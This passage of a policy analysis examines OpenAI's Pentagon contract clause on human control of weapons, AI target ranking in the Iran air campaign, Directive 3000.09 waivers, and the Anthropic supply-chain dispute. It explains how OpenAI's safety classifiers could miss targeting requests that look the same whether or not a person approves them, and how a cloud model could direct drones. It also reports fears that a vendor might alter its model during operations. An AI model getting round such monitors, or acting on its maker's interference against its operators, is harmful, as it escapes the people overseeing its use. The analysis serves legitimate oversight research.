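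A model could assign targets from the cloud, so OpenAI's cloud-only deployment may not prevent this. Even if an officer approves the assignments, it is arguable whether an operator has "selected" the targets when one keystroke approves 200 of them.

### Ranked target lists and the war with Iran

A language model that ranks targets for a person to approve is the most likely of these uses, and the clause does not restrict it. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), an official describes how this might work. Staff would give a generative AI system a list of possible targets and ask it to prioritize them, considering factors such as where aircraft are. According to the article, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok could in theory be used this way.

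Such a model is not a weapon system, so neither the directive nor the contract's promise of testing applies to it. Even if the directive did apply, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to prioritize selected targets. Because a person gives the order, the model neither acts independently nor directs a weapon. The promise about high-stakes decisions prevents the Pentagon from handing the approval to the model, but it does not limit how much the person approving relies on the ranking.

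The American air campaign against Iran, which used AI targeting on a large scale, began on 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI signed. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform made by Palantir, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours. By April the White House reported more than 13,000 in 38 days.

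Maven's main effect seems to be reducing the number of people needed. In a demonstration several years earlier, an Army corps used it to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003 (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). But Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear exactly how, and how much, American forces were using Maven and other AI tools in this war.

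On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students, by the Arms Control Association's count. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault and suggested that the targeting data may have been out of date, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school. It adds that the process for checking the intelligence behind a target was optional under American doctrine, and that it is unclear whether anyone followed it in this case.

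Critics quickly blamed AI for a deadly strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed people instead. In Air Force Times' summary, they said humans had curated the outdated data that went into Maven. Air Force Times also quotes a Ukrainian drone maker who had no inside knowledge but thought the strike looked like an attack on given coordinates.

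This explanation is plausible, but it covers only whether the software malfunctioned. A system working as designed could still have ranked the school highly because of an old record, and the ranking could have discouraged anyone from checking the target again. No published evidence shows whether this happened with Maven. NOTUS mentions reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate the first day's attacks, but those reports do not establish that Claude had any part in selecting the school.

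If the reported account is right, the directive's safeguards would not have prevented the strike even if they had applied to Maven. They test whether a weapon hits what its operator selected, and in Minab it apparently did. OpenAI's clause would not have applied even if Maven had been running an OpenAI model. In every official account, a person made the decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to KTVZ, which also reports that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI.

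The Pentagon has since expanded this use of AI. In March it made Maven a program of record, which gives the system stable funding. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command already uses it. In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that allows AI a larger role in designating targets, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), which draws on internal documents seen by Bloomberg.

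In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that overstates the pressure on any one officer, because many people were working in parallel and planners had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war. Still, neither the directive nor the clause sets a minimum time for a person to consider a target, or requires that person to see the evidence behind a model's ranking.

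## What happens to the pledge when the policy is waived or rewritten

OpenAI's clause, on its most plausible reading, bars the Pentagon from letting the company's model pick targets for a weapon that policy restricts to targets a person has selected. The Pentagon can lift that policy restriction without changing the contract. Its deputy secretary can waive a review, its leaders can reissue Directive 3000.09 or sign a separate memo, and its commanders can adopt new doctrine, some of it classified. Whether such a change also loosens the promise to OpenAI depends on which version of the rules the contract refers to.

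### Waiving the senior review

The Department of Defense directive lets the officials who conduct the senior review of an autonomous weapon ask the deputy secretary to waive that review for "urgent military need". These officials are the under secretaries for policy, for acquisition and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The directive does not define "urgent military need" or limit how long a waiver lasts.

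A waiver removes only the approvals and the checks that go with them, so the directive's general requirements on judgment, testing and legal review still apply. But the pledge depends on the approvals, because an operator chooses the targets of a drone that could choose its own only because commanders need approval to let the drone do so. If the deputy secretary waives the approval for such a drone, the pledge's clause stops applying to it that same day. The paragraph binding commanders is not on the list of things the deputy secretary may waive, but it only requires approval under a rule that is on the list, so it does not prevent this.

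Congress requires notice when the policy is waived or changed. Section 1061 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, and it may have a classified annex. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces the current one. Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 sets the same deadline for telling the committees about changes to the directive, and an act passed a year later requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

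All of these laws apply only after a waiver or revision has been made. None lets Congress block the change, and none requires the Pentagon to tell the public or its suppliers. In an air war as fast as the one against Iran, the thirty-day deadline is long enough that a notice could arrive after most of the strikes were over. If the Pentagon abolished the senior review, there would be nothing left to waive and the notices would stop.

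### Rewriting the directive or going around it

The Pentagon's procedure for changing a directive is slow. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), in force since January, allows 160 working days to coordinate, review and publish a reissued directive, not counting drafting. It allows 98 for an amendment to less than a quarter of the text. Lawyers must review either kind of change. Other parts of the department can object, but the office in charge may still proceed if it explains the disagreement to the official who signs the change. The secretary or deputy secretary can put a directive on a faster schedule.

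The same rules may make later changes easier. They limit most directives to 12 pages and bar them from including procedures, but the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 runs to more than 20 pages and describes how the senior review works. Unless it gets an exception, the next full version would have to move those steps into an instruction, a lesser document that an under secretary can approve. The rule OpenAI's clause depends on could then change without the secretary's signature.

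The defense secretary can also skip the procedure and set policy by memo. Unclassified memos go on a website that requires a Pentagon identity card, and they become public only after someone seeks clearance. Hegseth used a memo to replace the landmine policy in December 2025, and outsiders learned of it from a newspaper.

His counter-drone orders this autumn are a smaller example. In a memo of 28 September, Hegseth told the officials who approve counter-drone equipment to treat delay as an operational risk, and asked for a single process that would clear tested systems for use on military networks in days or weeks instead of months (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). He signed a corrected version 38 days later. It sends completed legal reviews through the legal adviser of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force instead of a deputy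 general counsel, and removes a line about that lawyer's part in reviews before fielding (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The Pentagon did not say why.

The memos are not evidence that the Pentagon has loosened human control, because neither article mentions Directive 3000.09 or human control, and many defenses against drones are exempt from senior review anyway. They do show that a memo can quickly rearrange a legal review. Officials must also now log any refusal as a "risk of inaction", which gives reviewers a reason to approve.

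Doctrine, the guidance that commanders and planners follow, can change separately from the directive, as it did in April 2026, when new targeting doctrine gave AI a larger role. Secondhand summaries of Bloomberg's report on that doctrine, such as the Russian outlet Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), do not establish that it dropped any requirement for human approval. But doctrine probably matters more than the directive for software that ranks targets, because the directive does not cover such software. It is unclear from the published terms whether doctrine counts as policy. If it does, new doctrine could also narrow the contract's promise about high-stakes decisions.

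### The revision that Trump ordered

President Trump started a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026, 14 weeks after OpenAI signed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to issue an update, which it must then review every year. A classified annex was due the same day.

The memorandum is vague about what should change. Trump wants the national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to use AI that is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that picked its own targets while an officer watched could meet that definition. The phrases "human control" and "human judgment" do not appear, and the only reference to human oversight is a complaint that competitors neglect it. The memorandum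 therefore neither instructs the Pentagon to weaken the directive's standard of human judgment nor protects it.

On its own, NSPM-11 ended one written requirement for human involvement. It rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 policy on AI, along with its "associated guidance", which included a framework forbidding agencies to use AI to take people out of the loop in actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Other nuclear policies may still require human involvement in those actions, so practice has probably not changed.

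Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. He worried that a rushed update could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then restrict American use of their bases. He added that an adversary could provoke such an incident by tampering with hastily fielded weapons. He also raised the possibility that a revision might curtail human judgment, but in the six questions he wanted answered by 26 June, he did not ask whether the Pentagon would keep the present standard. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him the following week, before his deadline.

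As of early December, three months after the date Trump set, no updated text of the directive can be found in public, nor can any report that the Pentagon has issued one. In the last detailed discussion, in late July, Just Security treated the update as still to come and suggested that it clarify how tightly an operator must define a group of targets.

The Pentagon may have missed the deadline. Ninety days include only about 62 working days, and the ordinary 160 working days, counted from the date of the order, would run to the end of January 2027. The Pentagon may also have made changes in a memo or the classified annex. A classified directive would be listed by number and date on the department's public website. So if the contract follows current policy, the public cannot be sure what the pledge covers today.

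### Static and dynamic reference

Lawyers call a contract's reference to an outside rule static if it means the rule as it stood on a given date, and dynamic if it includes later amendments. OpenAI says its contract is static because it refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to current standards even if it later changes them. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, said OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signature.

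Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published words do not freeze the law. They read the opening permission to use the system "for all lawful purposes" as meaning lawful on the day of use. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that a frozen rule later in the contract paragraph would contradict this permission as soon as the law changed.

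They are probably right about the permission, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a contract can forbid things that the law allows, as most software licenses do, and courts generally let a specific limit narrow a general permission. The limit here is that the system "will not be used" to direct certain weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That condition doesn't specify a date for the rules it refers to. The verb is in the present tense, and the natural reading is that one checks the policy when the question comes up.

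OpenAI's best evidence that the pledge is tied to the 2023 policy is the next sentence of the contract, which requires testing under "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)". Federal contracts routinely cite standard clauses by number and date, and the dated version continues to govern the contract after the government revises the clause. The date was therefore probably deliberate, but it appears in the promise about testing. To apply it to the earlier pledge, OpenAI would have to argue that the directive is the obvious "Department policy" and that nobody would mean two versions of one document in adjacent sentences. That argument is reasonable, but the drafters could have made it unnecessary by adding a few words.

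Howard and Versweyveld go further and read the testing sentence as only describing the directive, without creating any obligation. That seems too strong. "Must undergo" is the language of obligation, and the duty to test is written in the contract itself, so it does not matter much whether the rest of the directive is part of the contract.

The directive's date also doesn't identify a single version of its text. Under Pentagon rules, a directive keeps its original date if less than a quarter of it is amended, with the number and date of the change added underneath. The Pentagon could delete the paragraphs on senior approval, and the result might still be Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023. A court would probably look to the text as it stood when the pledge was signed, but the Pentagon could argue that the pledge refers to the amended version.

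The agreement's wording counts for more than OpenAI's intent. But if the Pentagon knew how OpenAI understood the clause and signed without objecting, a court might hold the Pentagon to that understanding. OpenAI published its reading on 28 February, and the two sides amended the agreement on 2 March without any public correction of it. The amendment also counts against OpenAI, because the company could have added a date fixing which version of the rules applies, and the published additions do not contain one. The new surveillance terms again refer to "applicable laws" without a date.

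Howard and Versweyveld point out that lawyers have a standard tool for this purpose, the freezing clause, under which only the law in force at signature governs an agreement. Such clauses appear mainly in international investment contracts, and the experts Howard and Versweyveld consulted had never seen one in American government procurement. The published terms don't include a freezing clause. The unpublished terms might, though it would be odd for OpenAI not to publish the sentence that best supported its case.

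### Whether the government could agree to a freeze

Howard and Versweyveld also doubt that even an explicit freeze would bind the government. This part of their argument is weaker, because most of their cases concern laws that prohibit what a contract promised. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), for example, a railroad had given an injured couple free passes for life, Congress later banned free passes, and the Supreme Court refused to enforce the deal. A looser weapons policy prohibits nothing, so the Pentagon could keep OpenAI's model out of autonomous weapons without breaking any law.

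They also cite *Stone v. Mississippi* (1879), in which the Court held that a state could outlaw lotteries although it had recently granted a lottery company a charter, because a government cannot sell its power to make law. But OpenAI's reading would leave Congress and the Pentagon free to change any rule, and would only prevent the Pentagon from using one company's product in the newly permitted way.

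The closest case is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989. The contracts required the institutions to comply with "all applicable statutes". Howard and Versweyveld report that the Court read this to include future statutes, which supports their reading of "applicable law" in OpenAI's contract. But the government lost the case because seven justices held that it had broken its promise, even though Congress was entitled to change the law. A similar ruling would be good for OpenAI, which says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

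The government's lawyers could also invoke the unmistakability doctrine, under which courts do not read a contract as giving up sovereign power unless it does so in unmistakable terms. If the doctrine applied, OpenAI would almost certainly lose, because the published wording does not state that the pledge would hold despite a change of policy. It is less clear that the doctrine applies. The leading opinion in *Winstar* held that it did not, because making the government pay for a broken promise left its power to legislate intact. The same reasoning would cover a supplier that ended its contract. However, a judge would be much more likely to demand unmistakable terms before ordering the military not to use a system in wartime.

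The sovereign acts doctrine protects the government from contract liability for the effects of its own public and general acts. Howard and Versweyveld quote a 2008 appeals court decision, *Conner Brothers v. Geren*, which calls the doctrine "inherent in every government contract". In that case the Army had kept a builder off a base after the September 2001 attacks and did not have to pay for the delay. A new directive for all autonomous weapons would be a public and general act. But the doctrine excuses the government when its act prevents it from performing, and a directive that permits more autonomy does not prevent the Pentagon from keeping a stricter promise. The defense would matter if a general order required a use the pledge forbids, such as an instruction to put every available model into autonomous weapons.

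The doctrine protects the government less when a change is aimed at a particular contract. In *Centex v. United States* (2005), the same appeals court held the government in breach because Congress had changed a tax rule specifically to take back a benefit that savings institutions had bargained for. OpenAI could cite that precedent if the Pentagon rewrote its policy to get around the clause. The precedent would be hard to use against a revision that a president ordered for every weapon.

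The government could therefore probably bind itself to a rule as it stood on a given date, at least to the extent that OpenAI could treat a departure from it as a breach. But the published clause does not clearly do this. Its human-control promise more likely refers to the policy as it changes over time, and only its wording on testing is fairly likely to refer to a fixed version.

### One drone under both readings

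Suppose the Pentagon has a loitering munition that can find its own targets, but has approved it only for targets that an operator selects. The clause then bars commanders from letting OpenAI's model choose the targets. Now suppose that in March 2027 the Pentagon reissues the directive and lets commanders switch the munition to autonomous attacks on vehicles on their own authority. The next day, the clause would no longer stop a commander from letting OpenAI's model choose which vehicles to attack.

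If the reference is dynamic, the pledge follows current policy, which no longer requires human control of this weapon against vehicles, so the Pentagon has kept its promise. If the reference is static, the pledge is tied to policy as it stood on 27 February 2026. That policy required an operator to select the targets, since nobody had approved anything else, so the Pentagon is in breach. The promise of testing holds in either case.

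| What the Pentagon does | Dynamic reference | Static reference |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the 2023 directive, gives no approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Waives senior review under the 2023 directive | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reissues the directive without the approval requirement | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Reissues the directive to require a person to select every target | Forbidden | Forbidden until officials approve the drone under the 2023 rules |

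The drawback of a static reference, shown in the last row, is that the contract would not become stricter if a later administration tightened the policy. The new policy would still bind commanders directly.

The static reading also preserves less than OpenAI's public statements suggest. It freezes the 2023 directive, which lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons or waive the review. After the revision in March 2027, those officials could hold the old review solely to satisfy the contract, approve the munition, and let the model choose its targets. The Pentagon would have complied with the rules in force at signature, but the use would still cross OpenAI's red line.

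## Who can check and enforce the pledge

If OpenAI is right that the Pentagon must follow the rules of February 2026 even after rewriting them, the promise would still do little unless somebody could notice a breach and act on it. OpenAI relies on four safeguards: its cloud-only deployment, its own safety software, its cleared engineers and its right to terminate the contract. Only the right to terminate depends on the human-control clause, because OpenAI would need to identify a term that the Pentagon had broken.

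### OpenAI's four safeguards

| Safeguard | What it could detect or stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | A copy of the model running on a drone or missile | A model choosing targets from a data center |
| Safety software | Requests that plainly ask the model to direct a weapon | Whether a person approves the result, or policy requires it |
| Cleared engineers | Misuse in projects they work on | Projects they do not see |
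| Right to terminate | Further use after a breach | The breach itself, and any use the clause permits |

The safety software is probably the most useful of the four. It includes classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI says it can update them and verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Tillipman (2026), in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, argues that this control may limit the Pentagon more than the contractual restrictions Anthropic wanted.

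Anthropic's experience supports that argument. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores recorded by a monitoring tool on its government models, and the tool could not block anything. OpenAI's system is an improvement if it works as described, but no outsider has confirmed that it does.

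But a classifier can check only what passes through the model. If a user asks the model to match forty vehicles with forty drones, the request may look the same whether an officer will review the matches or the drones will act on them at once. The request also does not show whether policy requires an operator to select targets for that type of drone, or whether the deputy secretary waived the review last week. A classifier therefore cannot reliably enforce the clause. It could come closer to enforcing OpenAI's unconditional red line, because refusing every request of this kind does not depend on Pentagon policy.

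Refusing all such requests would also block uses that the contract allows, and the Pentagon could object that it had bought the system for "all lawful purposes". In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman asks whether the refusals or that clause would prevail. The published terms don't settle this, though the section on refusals, which the government blacked out in the contract papers, might. Sam Altman told employees that he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If he is right, the Pentagon will tolerate refusals only while OpenAI's models are clearly better than the alternatives.

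The engineers could supply some of the context that a classifier lacks, since they can ask what a project is for. OpenAI has not said how many there are or which projects they can see. Their job is to help the users, and Altman has told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Under secrecy rules, an engineer who learned of a breach could report it to colleagues with the right clearance, an inspector general or a congressional committee, but not to the public, and perhaps not to every executive who would decide whether to terminate the contract.

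### Whether the weapon has to carry the model

OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous weapons need a model on board is true of weapons that must work without a data link, such as a drone whose radio is jammed. But one program can choose a target and another can guide the weapon to it. A model in a data center could pick vehicles to attack from sensor reports and send each drone a location. A small program from another company could then fly the drone there and guide its final dive. A large model is too slow to steer a drone, but it could easily choose a target for one that needs twenty minutes to arrive.

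The war with Iran suggests that the Pentagon would not need much new equipment to let a language model direct drones without human approval. Citing The Washington Post, Tillipman writes that Anthropic's model Claude was generating proposed targets through Palantir's Maven system on classified networks. Officials say that people made the decisions. Commanders could stop requiring that approval and connect the output to drones without installing a language model on any weapon.

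A cloud model could also write the targeting software that a drone carries. Neither the clause nor the cloud restriction would clearly prevent this, because the model would not be directing the weapon. The cloud restriction does limit weapons that fight without a connection, but it only weakly limits drones that receive their targets over a network.

### Enforcing a classified contract

The people most likely to know about a breach are the ones committing it. The Pentagon must notify Congress when it waives a senior review, but the notice has to identify only the weapon and need not name the company whose model chooses its targets. Nothing OpenAI has published entitles the company to receive that notice or to audit the Pentagon's use of the system beyond what OpenAI's own software records.

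Normally, only the parties to a contract can sue over it. The Pentagon made its promise to OpenAI, so the public, OpenAI's employees and the families of people killed in a strike could not enforce it. OpenAI may prefer not to accuse a large customer.

Its options would depend on the type of contract. Tillipman pointed out in March that OpenAI had not said which type it signed, and distinguishes several possibilities:

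- An ordinary procurement contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases. The government can order changes or end the contract for its own convenience. A supplier that objects usually has to keep performing while it pursues a claim, which can take months or years and normally ends in a payment of money.
- An "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes, falls outside that rulebook. The supplier has only the dispute procedures, remedies and termination rights that it negotiated. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was of this type.
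- A model can also reach the military inside another company's product, as Claude did through Maven. The developer's rights may then depend on its commercial contract with that company, and the Pentagon may have promised the developer nothing.

OpenAI oversimplified when it said it could terminate "as with any contract" if the government broke the terms. An ordinary procurement contract might require it to keep supplying the model during the dispute, while its rights under an other transaction agreement would depend on terms that the public has not seen.

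Money would be a poor remedy for a broken pledge. The Pentagon would have paid for the system, and OpenAI would struggle to prove that it lost money when the model chose targets it should not have. Secrecy could also stop a court from deciding the case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court ruled that when state secrets prevent a court from judging a contractor's defense, the court should leave both sides where they were when they sued.

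Ending the contract would at least stop further use, but only if the government let the supplier leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was available.

Most of the treaties described earlier gave more protection than OpenAI's contract does, through courts, panels or notice to other states. These checks often failed, but they put a government's conduct before someone who had reason to object and could do so publicly. Under the contract, the only outsider with a right to object is the supplier, which is bound by secrecy.

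### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best available evidence of the consequences a supplier faces for insisting on an unconditional limit. The terms under which the Pentagon used Claude had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time the department did not treat these terms as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, it told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

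On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general demand. In a strategy memo, he ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told it to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, in which case Hegseth's objection would extend to OpenAI's safety software.

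Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told him on 24 February that the concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential.

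Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours.

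A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Congress created the main version of this power in 2010 because it feared that an adversary might sabotage military technology. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying it mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the four-page justification for Anthropic's designation, dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the military had crossed the company's red lines. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

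### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it in public and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The evidence showed that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government no longer disputed this, but argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

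The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and on 8 April refused to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. The Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing things the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary.

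Critics say the court read the law too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what could make them a risk.

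Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defense work. Lin ruled against the broader measures, including the ban on all commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic.

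### What the refusal cost

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers. More than a hundred business customers asked the company about the consequences of dealing with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown during the spring. That is weak evidence against the estimate, because Lin had suspended most of the measures by then. However, Anthropic also had an interest in a high estimate.

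It is unclear how much of this punishment was for the limit itself. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic mainly for its public criticism, and a company that quietly held to the same limit might have lost only a contract. By the appeals court's reasoning, a supplier's limits can contribute to a reasonable fear that it will tamper with its product, so even a quiet company would be at risk. Either way, a supplier that saw what happened to Anthropic would have found a clause like OpenAI's much safer to sign.

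The Pentagon's choice of OpenAI also seems inconsistent with its stated fear that Anthropic might interfere with a model in use, which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI says it runs and updates safety software on the live system, which brings it closer to having that power, yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI the same day. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, interference may not have been its real concern, or OpenAI may have less control in practice than its announcement suggests.

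### The order to drop vendors that restrict use

In June Trump made the Pentagon's demand presidential policy. His memorandum NSPM-11, which also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, directs agencies to terminate contracts with vendors that restrict the government's use of their AI, though it allows waivers.

OpenAI's clause should not conflict with NSPM-11, because it prohibits only what the government's own rules already prohibit. The company's safety software is more likely to conflict with the memorandum if it refuses lawful requests. A limit like Anthropic's would probably need a waiver to stay in force. Under the directive on autonomous weapons, a waiver removes a safeguard, but here an official would have to grant one to keep a safeguard. A later official could presumably decline to renew it, so even an unconditional contract term would depend on the government's continued consent.

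The same idea may spread beyond national security. Tillipman reported in March that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had proposed a clause that would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies.

### Elected officials or vendors

The government argues that decisions about force belong to elected leaders and the officials they appoint. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said that the president and the public should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The underlying worry is serious, because voters cannot remove a company's managers, and commanders who rely on a model would be in trouble if its maker withdrew it during a war. Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon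 it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, it was a bad arrangement for a military that might have only minutes to act.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations and accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Michael pointed to an Anthropic executive who had asked another vendor about Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose does not prevent a government from pursuing that purpose with another product. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors supports this reply. The reply would be weaker if every leading laboratory adopted the same limit, or if commanders could not replace the model quickly.

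Manufacturers also commonly tell buyers what their equipment cannot safely do, and Anthropic's objection was partly a warning of this kind. Such a warning justifies a limit only while the models are unreliable, so a permanent ban on autonomous weapons would need a moral or political reason.

Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should settle these questions, rather than vendors and the Pentagon through contracts. This seems the best reply to the government's argument. Where no statute applies, "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the department that wants to use the weapon and writes its own policy. If elected officials should set the limits on force, that is at least as good a reason for Congress to legislate as for a defense secretary to decide alone. On autonomous weapons, Congress has so far mostly asked the Pentagon for notices and reports.

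## Proposals to put a fixed rule in place of the condition

In June 2026, within days of President Trump's order to revise Directive 3000.09, several senators proposed writing human involvement in the use of force into law. A law requiring human control would strengthen OpenAI's clause, because the Pentagon could no longer release itself from the pledge by reissuing a directive. But a statute can also contain vague words and escape clauses.

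### The Senate committee's text

The proposal that got furthest was part of the Senate's annual defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved 18 to 9 in June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the sections on AI largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted them into its draft. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

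Its firmest rule would bar the Pentagon, without exception, from using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Congress had declared in December 2024 that AI should not weaken the principle that using nuclear weapons requires positive human action, but that was only a statement of policy. The new rule would not stop AI from selecting nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned.

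The rule on other weapons is much looser. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the draft as barring lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS reports that the rule covers the planning of attacks and that the bill does not detail what the judgment would look like.

That phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which does not define it either. If Congress enacted it, the Pentagon could not delete the words, but it could apply its own broad reading and loosen that reading later without asking Congress. The Pentagon would still decide what the phrase means, much as it does under OpenAI's clause. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems".

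The less quotable parts of the committee's text would probably have more effect. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that, according to the committee's summary, the text would put the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons into law and create a central repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents to Congress.

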